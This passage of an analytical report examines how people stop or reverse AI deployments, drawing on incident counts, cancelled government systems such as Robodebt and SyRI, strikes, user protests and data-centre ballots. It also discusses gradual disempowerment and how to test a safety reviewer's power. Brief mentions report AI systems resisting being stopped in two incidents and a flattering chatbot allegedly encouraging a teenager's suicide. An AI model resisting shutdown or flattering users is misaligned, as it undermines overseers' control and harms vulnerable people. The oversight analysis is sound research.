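He defines a stop strictly, excluding any withdrawal made after the harm is complete. He therefore records no stop for a security robot that ran into a small child in a Californian shopping mall in 2016, even though the mall took its robots out of service within days. The definition is hard to apply consistently. He does count Uber's suspension of self-driving tests in 2018, although one of its cars had already killed a pedestrian. Both companies acted after the injury and may have prevented further injuries.

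Perez then asked whether someone could have stopped the 972 systems that kept going. In 340 cases, a stop was available and nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent, because somebody would first have had to create a legal power or build a technology. He found no case in which stopping was impossible even in principle, but he counted a stop as possible even if it required a safety device that nobody had invented at the time.

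Of the 632 cases, 506 lacked legal or institutional authority and the other 126 lacked technology. The split depends heavily on the kind of harm and how independently the system acted.

| | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share lacking authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Harm through information | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
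| System that does not act as an agent | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System that assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agent acting with little supervision | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The row for agents is based on only 35 incidents. Perez defines agents broadly enough to include self-driving cars and patrolling robots, and only six of the 30 incidents that lacked a technical means of stopping involved software agents. The finding makes sense for a car that cannot recognise a lorry in its path, but it is much weaker evidence about programs like the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

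Agents were nevertheless stopped more often than other systems, in 32 per cent of incidents compared with 18 per cent. Perez can't say whether this is because people are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous. Many of the agents are vehicles, and in some places a self-driving car needs a permit that a regulator can suspend, as California suspended Pony.ai's in 2021. AI systems might also resist being stopped, which would delay the stop, but Perez found only two such cases among the 1,213.

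### How far to trust the count

The two language models often disagreed. They gave the same answer on what had stopped a system in about 80 per cent of incidents, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60 per cent. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, since most incidents involved no stop. Researchers allow for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

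The two models' kappa was 0.46 for what had stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Perez settled the disagreements himself or by rules he had fixed beforehand. He also checked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five, apparently because both models had made the same mistake.

Much of the disagreement was over cases where an operator could have switched off its own system but had no legal duty to. One coder might say that a stop was available and unused, and another that nobody had the authority to require it. The models split this way on 273 of the 972 incidents. Where no other rule settled such a case, Perez classed the stop as available, though the people who wanted the system stopped had no way to make the operator do so.

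The finding that authority was usually missing depends even more on how Perez classified harm from AI-generated material that spreads through online platforms, such as fake videos of real people. He told both models to class it as a legal gap, reasoning that the main thing missing was a duty to take the material down. But no technology can reliably screen out all such material in advance, so a reader could just as well call the gap technical.

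He tested this by reversing the 78 cases in which he had used the rule to settle a disagreement. The share lacking authority fell from 80 per cent to 77 if he treated those stops as available, or to 68 if he treated the gap as technical. That test leaves out the many cases in which the models had applied the rule themselves. Claude's reasons cited the rule in 331 of the 506 cases lacking authority. Excluding those 331 leaves 175 cases lacking authority and 126 lacking technology, which lowers the share to 58 per cent.

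The estimate that 80 per cent of incidents involved no stop is more robust. It is 83 per cent among the 677 incidents that both models classified identically, and about 86 per cent if every contested case goes the other way. But it comes from a database of things that went wrong, which can leave out faults fixed before they cause harm. Suppose companies find 1,000 dangerous faults and quietly fix 700 before anyone is hurt. The other 300 cause harm, and somebody interrupts 60 of those. If the database records 200 of the harmful cases, including 40 of the interrupted ones, and just ten of the quiet fixes, it will show a stop in 24 per cent of its entries, when the true figure is 76 per cent.

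Nobody knows how many fixes are made without publicity. The database includes near-harms but labels them inconsistently, and it over-represents recent and visible incidents. It is good evidence that people seldom interrupt publicly reported AI harms while they are happening, but it can't show how often people stop dangerous systems overall.

### Public systems that governments cancelled

Redden and colleagues found 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned by 2020. Three ended during development and nine after a pilot. In another 18 cases, the authorities acted pre-emptively, mostly by banning facial recognition. The other 31 ended after they were already in use.

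Officials' doubts about whether a system worked contributed to 31 of the 61 endings, criticism or protest from civil society to 26, critical reporting to 24 and legal action to 19. Usually, several of these factors contributed to the same ending. Of the 31 systems that ended after coming into use, 18 did so because of a government review or a legal challenge. The study included ten lawsuits, most of them brought by affected people and campaigners. Eight succeeded, one was still pending, and in the tenth the government gave up the system before a court could review it.

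We can't tell from these numbers how often governments cancel harmful systems, because few governments publish a list of the systems they use. Sixty-one cancellations would be a large share of 100 harmful systems but a tiny share of 10,000. The cases came from asking experts and searching public documents, so the count probably misses many systems that ended quietly. Governments have kept cancelling systems since then. In January 2025 the *Guardian* reported that British officials had dropped at least half a dozen AI prototypes meant for the welfare system, which suggests that cancellation before full use is still fairly common.

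*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studies 40 campaigns to end the use of particular algorithms in public bodies and companies. It describes six phases, which can repeat or overlap. People discover the algorithm or its harms, gather evidence, spread the word and argue with its owner. The owner or an authority then decides what to do. If they abandon the algorithm, someone has to wind it down and deal with its effects.

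By the end of the study, the owners had abandoned 24 of the 40 algorithms in at least one place. The researchers picked well-documented cases, so this 60 per cent is not the success rate of campaigns in general. The timing is more informative. In both Pittsburgh and Oregon, the public took much longer to find out about a program than Oregon took to decide to stop using one. Pittsburgh used a predictive policing program for over a year before the public learned that it existed. Oregon's pilot of a program that scored reports of child abuse had been going for four years, but the state decided to stop using it two weeks after an article by the Associated Press.

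Withdrawals forced by courts or government agencies often took several years, much longer than those owners chose to make. Courts are slow, but part of the difference arises because owners who give in early never end up in court. Suing is also expensive. In Idaho, lawyers for disabled people whose care budgets an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before reaching a settlement.

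### Robodebt and SyRI

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long a decision to withdraw a system can take, even when the problem is known. From 2016, the government used software to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months without a job, averaging made it look as if they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while they were unemployed. The government could then demand its money back, and people who received a notice had to prove that they did not owe the debt.

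A royal commission later established that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the plan might be unlawful without new legislation. Newspapers reported wrong debts within months of the full launch. In 2017 a tribunal member began ruling that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, so no higher court had to settle the question, and other people kept receiving notices. The scheme ran for nearly four years, according to Redden and colleagues.

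In November 2019, shortly before judgment in a test case, the government stopped raising debts by averaging alone. About a week later, the Federal Court set aside the debt of Deanna Amato, who had brought the case. Perez classes this as a stop by a court, which is defensible even though the government stopped first, because the coming judgment probably forced it to stop. Collingridge's dilemma doesn't explain Robodebt well, since officials had a warning about its legality before it began. The government had also budgeted for the expected savings, so stopping the scheme meant finding the money elsewhere.

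The government agreed in 2020 to refund more than A$700 million, and in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Money can make up for a debt that somebody should never have paid, but not for all the other harm. Some people had lost their homes or become ill, and the royal commission heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

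The Dutch government stopped using a program called System Risk Indication, or SyRI, after losing in court. From 2014 the law had allowed the government to combine records on work, taxes, benefits, housing and debts in SyRI, which flagged people for investigation as possible fraudsters. Cities used it in only a few projects, mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil society groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued in 2018. On 5 February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because nobody outside the government could check how the program chose people. The government did not appeal.

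SyRI had been lawful on paper for about six years when the court ended it, including nearly two years after the groups went to court. The judges objected to the lack of safeguards but left the state free to combine records under a better law. In 2024 the Dutch senate passed a broader law, which opponents call "Super SyRI", on sharing data between public bodies and private companies.

Switching a system off doesn't correct its earlier decisions either. Johnson and colleagues found that the owner left those decisions in place in most of the cases they studied where the algorithm had been used. As far as they could find, employers did not reconsider job applications that software had rejected, and officials did not reopen child-welfare cases it had led them to close. In a rare exception in August 2020, the British authorities published school grades assigned by an algorithm, then cancelled them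 within days and used teachers' assessments instead. By then, some universities had already filled their places.

The Arkansas case is more typical. It took three years for a court to end the use of an algorithm that had cut disabled people's home care hours. The state then paid $460,000 to three of them, while hundreds of others who had lost care in the same way got nothing.

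## How workers, users and local communities stop or change a deployment

The disabled people in Arkansas had no authority over the algorithm that cut their care, so they needed a court that did. People without that authority can sometimes stop or change a deployment without going to court. They can refuse to work with a system, refuse to buy it, or refuse to let a company build near their homes, and they can vote and protest. They still have no right to make the decision themselves, so these actions work only if a company or a politician needs their labour, money, land or votes.

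| Means | What it can reach | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding labour | Usually one use of AI in one industry, or the model itself if the developer's own staff refuse | The employer can do without the workers |
| Refusing to buy or use | A product or one of its features | Too few customers leave, or the people affected are not the customers |
| Refusing sites and permits | A data centre | The company builds elsewhere, or has already started |
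| Voting | Local building rules directly, and national laws through representatives | Nobody puts the question on a ballot |
| Protest | A decision that one official or executive can quickly reverse | The person in charge has no alternative ready, or doesn't fear the protesters |

### What strikes have put into contracts

Hollywood's film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly because they feared that studios would generate rough scripts with a language model and then pay writers the lower fee for a rewrite. The agreement that ended the strike removed most of the saving from doing this. According to the contract text from the writers' union (WGA, 2023), a studio that gives a writer a generated screenplay to revise must tell her that AI generated it and pay her at least the minimum fee for writing a screenplay herself. The generated text can't reduce her credit.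 The studio can't require her to write with a program such as ChatGPT, and she needs its consent to use one.

These terms govern how studios use AI on the productions that the agreement covers. They don't stop studios from generating scripts or affect the models themselves. In 2023 the two sides also left open whether studios could use writers' scripts to train AI. The next agreement, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030, keeps the earlier terms and requires studios to notify the union in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment, but WGA (2026) describes no right to refuse the licence. The union's main concern in 2026 was its health fund, which was short of money partly because the industry had fewer jobs, so the union may have had little bargaining power left for AI.

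American dockworkers got stricter terms. After a three-day strike in October 2024, those on the East and Gulf coasts won a 62 per cent pay rise over six years and new limits on automation, and nearly 99 per cent of those voting approved the deal, Fortune (2025) reports. The *Master Contract*, published by the employers' alliance, USMX, forbids fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment until September 2030, defining "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction". It also forbids remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships, and the use of AI for clerical work. The previous contract already banned full automation, according to S&P Global (2023).

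For other new technology, the employer must notify the union before buying anything, and local negotiators have 120 days to agree on staffing and protections. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days, the dispute must go to arbitration within another 30, and the arbitrator has 30 days after the hearings end to decide. An employer who meets resistance at every step waits about seven months, plus the time the hearings take. The arbitrator's decision binds both sides, so the union can delay and reshape most technology but can't refuse it indefinitely.

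An employer who breaks these rules pays $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. From October 2026 an experienced dockworker's basic rate is $54 an hour, or $108,000 for 2,000 hours. A year's penalty therefore equals the basic pay of about 34 workers, so an employer who could replace 50 might decide to pay it. But if the employer refuses to admit breaking the rules, the contract also lets the union withhold labour, which could cost a port far more.

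The contract still leaves a lot of room for automation. Employers can install more semi-automated cranes for stacking containers if they add one job per crane. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* points out that this is still less work than ordinary cranes would provide, and that the Port of Virginia plans to add 36 such cranes to its existing 116. The union made a similar bargain over shipping containers, accepting them in return for a share of the savings. Since 1960 employers have paid a royalty on each ton of containerised cargo that union members have not packed or unpacked, and some of that money supplements the dockworkers' wages.

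Staff at an AI developer can have more influence because they build the systems. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, but the Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers, and in 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. The AI company employees who asked in July 2026 for an option to slow down are in a similar position. Their employers can ignore a letter much more easily than a threat to leave like the one OpenAI's staff made in 2023.

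### Users who object, and users who want a system back

In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that would save pictures of a person's screen every few seconds so that AI could search them. Security researchers and customers objected that a thief could use it to see almost everything the person had done. Within a month Microsoft had switched the feature off by default and postponed its release. Users had changed the deployment but not stopped it, and Microsoft released Recall to the public in April 2025 with stronger protections.

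Users can also force a company to keep a system running. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed its older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menu. Many people liked GPT-4o's warmer manner or had built their work around the model, and they complained loudly. The next day Altman promised to give it back to paying subscribers, and OpenAI soon did.

OpenAI had withdrawn a flattering version of the same model that April. Later in August, the parents of a Californian teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. The users who won GPT-4o back had prolonged the deployment of a model that other people considered dangerous, so listening to users does not necessarily make a company more cautious.

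The users' success was also temporary. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but the company did not change its decision. They could not run a copy themselves because OpenAI had never published the model's weights.

People can't stop a system by refusing to buy it if they were never its customers. A benefits claimant can't switch to another agency, and a job applicant doesn't pay for the program that rejects her. They may have to protest instead, as English school pupils did in 2020.

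The government had cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, instead set grades with a statistical model that combined each school's past results with its teachers' rankings of their pupils. When A-level results came out on 13 August, nearly 40 per cent of grades were lower than the teachers had proposed. Pupils protested outside the Department for Education. On 17 August the government backed down and let pupils have their teachers' grades, or the model's where those were higher.

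The pupils had advantages over the victims of Robodebt. Hundreds of thousands of families got their results on the same morning and could compare them, whereas Robodebt's letters reached people separately over several years. Ministers also had a replacement ready, because the teachers' grades were already on file. Besides the protests, ministers faced pressure from Scotland's decision to abandon a similar system six days earlier and from lawyers who were preparing challenges.

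People who protest against AI development as a whole have a much harder task. In September 2025, a few went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Both companies kept developing AI, for which they had no obvious substitute.

### Towns that refuse data centres

AI companies need data centres, which need land, water, electricity and usually local permission. On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on at least 45 measures, mostly in towns and cities, about whether to allow data centres, according to Thornton and Ford's *US midterms*. Almost all the restrictions passed, including 21 in Ohio by the count in Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

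Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens rather than officials first proposed more than half of the measures. It also cites a claim by the group Data Center Resistance that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in making the gap look large, but if the figure is even roughly right, outspending the local campaigns was not enough to win these votes.

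Some of the restrictions are permanent bans, while others are temporary pauses or limits on size. A Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). A developer might still be able to build one that uses less water. States can also intervene through the electricity supply. Texas paused grid approvals in August 2026, with exceptions, and its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has called for an immediate moratorium on data-centre projects until the state has more thorough regulation.

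The campaigners' one clear defeat was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people. Residents learned in September 2025 that Applied Digital planned a large data centre there, and construction began less than a month later. They gathered enough signatures for a ballot measure in three days, but construction had been under way for about a year by the time they voted. The mayor and the local chamber of commerce opposed the measure, and about three quarters of voters rejected it.

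Winning might not have helped the campaigners much. A town councillor told Thornton and Ford that the company could have tried to remove its site from the town's boundaries, taking the tax revenue with it. Applied Digital had considered nearby Fargo before choosing Harwood, so it had already shown it could move. If a town refuses a building, the company may put it in the next town, and a model trained there will work just as well for the people who refused.

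Local refusals have had only a small measured effect on data centre construction nationally. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, American communities have passed more than 300 bans, but these have delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts. That is about 6 per cent of the 38 gigawatts that Tom's Hardware expects to come into operation by 2027.

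This comparison probably understates the effect, because it leaves out projects that companies never proposed in places where they expected a refusal. Tom's Hardware also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their largest ones face delays. Replacing a one-gigawatt site would take 40 sites of 25 megawatts, and each may need its own permission. If enough towns refused, they could slow the training of new models, but they would have no say over which model a company delayed or how it used the computers it already had.

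### What people tell pollsters and what they have obtained

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 72 per cent of American voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Heatmap found 75 per cent opposition in August, and Ohio Northern University found 55 per cent among Ohio adults in October. The polls used different wording and surveyed different groups, but all three found majority opposition. In towns that held a vote, opponents mostly won.

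People have obtained much less on AI itself. Gallup found in 2025 that 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. By late November 2026, Congress had not passed the bills that would make such rules mandatory for frontier developers. Americans had no direct vote on whether a company should release a model, and a town council can't put that question on its ballot.

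In their account of the data-centre votes, Thornton and Ford describe voters' worries about electricity bills and about how little the public learns before construction starts. Someone with those worries may be happy to use a chatbot that runs in another state, so the votes should not be read as votes against AI. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, 62 per cent of Americans in May 2026 reported using generative AI for work or in their personal lives.

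People answering a poll can also state a preference without giving anything up for it. Harwood's voters had to consider their local taxes, and most sided with the data centre. The leader of the campaign there blamed the ballot wording, which he said would have made even him vote no. Support for slower AI development might also fall if people had to give up a service they used, though nobody has offered them that choice.

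### Whether many separate choices add up to control

Most decisions to use AI, such as a school buying a marking program or an insurer letting software sort its claims, are too small for a ballot or a strike. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that so many separate decisions leave people with a great deal of control. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread much as electricity and the internet did. They expect control to be "primarily in the hands of people and organizations", and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI.

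Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on the difference between what a model can do and what people do with it. After a laboratory develops a new ability, somebody has to build a product around it, organisations have to change how they work, and regulators may have to approve the result. Each step takes time, and different people can refuse at each one. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they call these steps speed limits. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the same work, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades. He and Kapoor call this their median forecast and give no probabilities for it.

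Narayanan and Kapoor put less weight than others do on stopping a model at the laboratory. The follow-up describes attempts to prevent dangerous AI from spreading as brittle, because they rely on a single chokepoint. It argues instead for spreading defences throughout society, so that protection does not depend on any single refusal.

Business surveys partly support the claim that adoption is slow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a US Census Bureau survey, found that 18 per cent of American firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Of those firms, 57 per cent used it in three or fewer parts of the business. But large firms adopt sooner, and the 18 per cent rises to 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Individuals have adopted AI faster still, as Stanford's 62 per cent shows.

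Slow adoption doesn't prove that people have a choice. A firm might take five years to install an AI system because it lacks skilled staff, while believing the whole time that it will go bankrupt without the system.

Like Sienicki and Sienicki, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider whether people could permanently lose influence by gradually delegating to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this could happen even if every AI system does what its owner wants. In its account, economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. Less visibly, companies also need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does the work instead, companies and governments lose much of their reason to keep people content.

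A strike would put less pressure on an employer if machines could do most of the work. Suppose a strike costs a port $10 million a day when people do all the work. If machines could do 90 per cent of it, the strike would cost $1 million a day, and the employer could hold out ten times as long for the same loss. The dockworkers won their limits on automation while the ports still needed them. If they had waited until the machines were in place, they would have had much less bargaining power.

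This outcome could come about even if nobody wanted it. Each decision to adopt AI may be sensible, but Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to work as it does in Dafoe's account, so that managers who resist are replaced by those who don't. They also doubt that governments would reliably correct the problem. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would have money to spend, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can give less attention to their citizens.

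People might also keep making the final choice but lose control of the options, like reviewers who read only the changes that a program ranks as risky. Benjamin Boudreaux of the think tank RAND calls this agenda control in *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). He thinks thousands or millions of reasonable delegations could leave no human really deciding anything. He suggests tracking how often people override AI's recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many tasks they hand over.

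*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes these gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving while companies still needed people for half their work, strikes and taxes would keep some of their force. The dockworkers' contract is a small interruption of this kind, though it expires in 2030 and covers one industry on two coasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor need evidence that organisations can refuse AI, or give it up after trying it, and survive. Slow adoption alone doesn't show this. Amsterdam dropped its welfare model without much trouble, but a city doesn't lose residents to a competitor with better software. A bank or law firm that went back to working without AI and kept its customers would be better evidence.

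Kulveit and colleagues would have to show that people are losing influence in many organisations at once, and that those who notice can't get it back. They propose measuring AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much money it spends unsupervised. They note that American workers' share of national income has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. A fall would not prove them right, because profits can grow faster than wages for other reasons. But if the share stays near 60 per cent while AI takes over more tasks, companies will still be paying people for work they need, and strikes will still cost them money.

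## What evidence would tell a real power from an apparent one

Nobody publishes a measure of people's power to stop an AI release. A count of the releases they have stopped would be ambiguous, because a head of safety who blocked none in three years could be either powerless or so feared that developers never sent her a bad one. Economists call this problem observational equivalence. Both explanations predict the same record, so collecting more of it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

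### Influence that leaves no trace

The political scientist Carl Friedrich described the problem in the 1930s with a story about Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office. When Crowe was asked privately how much public opinion affected foreign policy, he replied that it had forced the Foreign Office to change course only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich thought Crowe had forgotten that officials discussed almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to their plans. When they guessed right, they had no policy to reverse, so Crowe's answer left out the public's influence in those cases.

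Counting how often decisions are overruled can miss a great deal, because officials may hold back when they expect opposition. Before the First World War, nobody had to overrule the British foreign secretary, Lord Grey, because he hesitated to announce that Britain was prepared to fight alongside France and Russia, believing the cabinet would have to resign if he did.

Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. He expected a group that had visibly reversed one decision to influence many others that nobody reversed. One well-known refusal by a safety reviewer could affect releases for years, because developers would remember it when they planned later models. But a company could also use the rule to explain away any sign that its safety committee is weak, by claiming that the committee has never refused anything because everyone respects it.

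Congress may hold few hearings on regulatory agencies because it has little control over them, or because the agencies already fear it. American political scientists argued for a long time over which was true in the 1970s, when hearings were few and many observers concluded that the agencies did as they liked. In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), Weingast and Moran pointed out that hearings could be a "club behind the door", and that the more the agencies feared them, the fewer Congress would need to hold.

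If Congress controls an agency, the agency's work should change when the politicians overseeing it want something different, which the other explanation does not predict. In *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, Weingast and Moran (1983) tested this on the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. They measured the views of senators on its oversight subcommittee using ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobby group. Between 1964 and 1976, when the subcommittee was rated more liberal, the commission brought a larger share of its cases under a consumer credit law that liberal senators favoured, and a smaller share under an older law protecting small businesses.

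The 1976 election then changed almost the whole subcommittee, and only two of its six members in 1977 had served on it the year before. Its average rating fell from 57 to 26 in the next two years, while the full Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. In 1979 Congress attacked the commission in public hearings, and over the next two years it halted some of the commission's most controversial investigations. Most people thought Congress was finally regaining control of the agency. Weingast and Moran thought a new subcommittee was reversing what the old one had asked for, since as late as 1977 Congress had criticised the commission for moving too slowly.

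Critics replied in letters to the magazine Regulation. Paul Chassy argued that the number of small-business cases fell mainly because the commission's chairman had left. Robert Katzmann objected that the study had ignored the House of Representatives. He also argued that the subcommittee had changed just as business lobbying was improving and people of all parties were losing patience with the commission.

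The political scientist Terry Moe made a broader criticism in 1987. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of student notes on his article, he thought the theory assumed that Congress had control and illustrated how that control might work, without proving that it existed. He also thought the theory neglected President Nixon, whose two successive choices as chairman had made a sleepy agency active. If so, the senators and the commission could have moved in the same direction without the senators having much control.

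### Changing the reviewer

The same kind of test would work inside an AI company, even if its head of safety has never refused a release. Suppose a lenient head of safety takes over from a strict one. If developers start proposing riskier releases before the new head has decided anything, they had probably been holding back because of the strict one. If their proposals stay the same, the strict head probably had less influence than people thought.

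Moe's objection would apply here too, because a company may change its head of safety just as a new chief executive arrives or a rival catches up. The same problem arises with the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, an official who for four centuries argued against every candidate for sainthood. Pope John Paul II stripped the office of its power in 1983, and then canonised more people than his predecessors of the previous five centuries put together, Rosenbacke and colleagues report. But the same reform simplified the rest of the procedure, and the pope wanted more saints, so weakening the office may account for much less of the increase than it seems to.

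A company could run a cleaner experiment by randomly assigning each small software change to a strict or a lenient reviewer, and telling the developers which one they would get before they finished preparing it. If they prepared safer changes for the strict reviewer, she would have influenced them without refusing anything. A company that makes hundreds of changes a day could learn this within weeks, but it releases too few whole models to run the same experiment on them.

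### What thirty quiet releases are worth

Even without an experiment, a record with no stops is some evidence, and its strength can be calculated. Suppose thirty releases pass without a stop. A powerless reviewer would produce that record every time. If a real reviewer catches every release that deserves stopping, she produces it only when none of the thirty deserved it. If each release independently deserves stopping with probability q, the chance of that is

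(1 − q)³⁰

For q = 2 per cent, this is about 0.55. The record is then 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8, times as likely if the reviewer is powerless as if her power is real. To update their odds that she is powerless, a person multiplies their starting odds by this number, called the likelihood ratio.

| Share of releases that deserve stopping | Chance of no stops with a real reviewer | Likelihood ratio in favour of "no power" |
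|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.55 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 24 to 1 |
| 10% of plans, but developers drop nine in ten of the bad ones before review | 0.72 | 1.4 to 1 |

If 2 per cent of releases deserved stopping, someone who starts out thinking the odds are 3 to 1 that the reviewer's power is real would still lean that way. If 10 per cent did, the same person should end up thinking the odds are nearly 8 to 1 that the reviewer is powerless. People who disagree about how dangerous AI models are can therefore reason correctly from the same thirty releases to opposite conclusions.

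The last row applies Friedrich's rule to 100 plans, ten of them bad. Developers who fear the reviewer drop nine of the bad plans, so she sees one bad plan among 91 and will usually get through thirty releases without having to refuse any. A record of no refusals, which seemed to be strong evidence against her power, is therefore almost no evidence against it. If the developers dropped all ten bad plans, the ratio would be exactly 1 to 1.

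### Planting releases that should fail

A company can get better evidence by giving the reviewer releases it knows are bad. Airports test their security staff this way. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got fake weapons or explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The screeners had full authority to stop a bag, and they stopped plenty of ordinary ones, so neither the rules nor a count of confiscated items would have revealed this weakness.

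Suppose someone plants ten releases that should fail. A real reviewer catches each one with probability 0.8. A reviewer who approved everything would catch none, so a single refusal would clear her of being a complete rubber stamp. To make the test harder, suppose that a rubber stamp still stops each bad release with probability 0.3, because some faults are so glaring that a colleague points them out. If the reviewer catches eight and misses two, the likelihood ratio in favour of real power is

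(0.8 / 0.3)⁸ × (0.2 / 0.7)² ≈ 209

Catching six of the ten would favour real power by only 2.4 to 1, and catching five would favour the rubber stamp by almost 4 to 1. So ten tests can settle the matter only if the result is clear.

This evidence can be combined with the record of quiet releases. The figure of 24 to 1 assumed that a real reviewer never misses a bad release. If one release in ten is bad, and a real reviewer would catch 80 per cent of the bad ones while a rubber stamp would stop 30 per cent, thirty quiet releases favour the rubber stamp by 4.9 to 1. Eight catches out of ten would outweigh that. Someone who started with even odds would then favour real power by about 43 to 1.

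All of these numbers hold only if the planted faults are about as hard to find as real ones, the reviewer can't tell which releases are tests, and the ten results are independent. A company would have to check each of these assumptions. If it planted the same fault ten times, it would learn little more than it would from one test, and one catch favours real power by only 2.7 to 1.

The test also has to include sound releases. A reviewer who refuses everything would catch all ten bad ones, but she would be useless, and the company would soon stop listening to her. Perez notes that stopping an escalator without cause can likewise injure its riders. One simple score is the share of bad releases she refuses minus the share of sound ones she refuses. If she refuses eight of ten bad releases and one of ten sound ones, her score is 0.7. If she refuses eight of each, her score is zero, because her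 decisions don't depend on whether a release is sound.

Even a perfect score doesn't show whether the chief executive would accept her refusal of a model that customers are waiting for. The company never intended to launch the planted releases, so it lost nothing when she refused them.

### Why a stop can mislead

A real stop avoids that problem but can be misleading in other ways. The company may have wanted to stop anyway, perhaps because the product was unfinished or a rival had just launched a better one. Or it may have had little to lose, as when OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra but could keep selling the earlier Astra.

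A cancelled launch is stronger evidence that safety staff have real power when the company had little commercial reason to cancel. Suppose a company whose safety staff have real power would cancel a certain flawed launch 60 per cent of the time, while a company that ignores its safety staff would cancel it 30 per cent of the time for commercial reasons. A cancellation then favours real power by only 2 to 1. If the product was finished, popular and worth $500 million, the second company might cancel only 2 per cent of the time. If the first would still cancel 60 per cent of the time, a cancellation would favour real power by 30 to 1. These percentages are invented, and no outsider knows the true ones.

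A short stop is harder to judge. Engineers may find and fix the fault in two weeks, which leaves no reason to wait longer. But if the company restarts that soon with nothing fixed, the stop was probably for show, or someone with more power overruled it. An outsider therefore needs to know what changed during the stop as well as how long it lasted.

If a rival releases a similar model while a company has stopped deploying its own, that is evidence that the company can't prevent an ability from becoming available, but not that it lacks control over its own model.

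A large number of stops isn't necessarily a good sign either. Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather read the reason for each stop than count the stops, because frequent stops may come from vigilant supervisors or from developers who keep sending them bad work.

### Ranking the evidence

The best evidence of real power is whatever would be hardest to produce without it. By that standard, the main kinds rank roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest.

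| Evidence | What it tests best | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A stop that costs the decider | Freedom from pressure by rivals and investors | The decider may gain something less visible, such as a better reputation |
| A stop over an executive's objection | Whether the reviewer has authority of her own | The executive may have objected only for the record |
| A decision changed after a challenge | Whether warnings reach the decider and matter | Developers may put in something they expect to give up |
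| A timed drill | Whether an order actually stops the system, and how fast | Staff may know the drill is coming |
| A planted test | Whether the reviewer notices faults | The faults may be easier than real ones |
| A written rule | Who has the right to decide | Nobody may follow it |

Which of the first two kinds of evidence is stronger depends on whose power is in question. A costly stop by a chief executive is excellent evidence that the company could still choose to stop despite competition. It is hardly any evidence that the safety staff have power, since they may have had no part in the decision. A stop that the chief executive opposed would be stronger evidence of their power, even if it cost the company very little.

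Planted tests rank low despite the 209 to 1 figure, because it is evidence that the reviewer can recognise a bad release and is willing to refuse it, but not that the company would obey her. A drill goes further, since someone gives an order and a running system has to stop, but neither test can replace the other.

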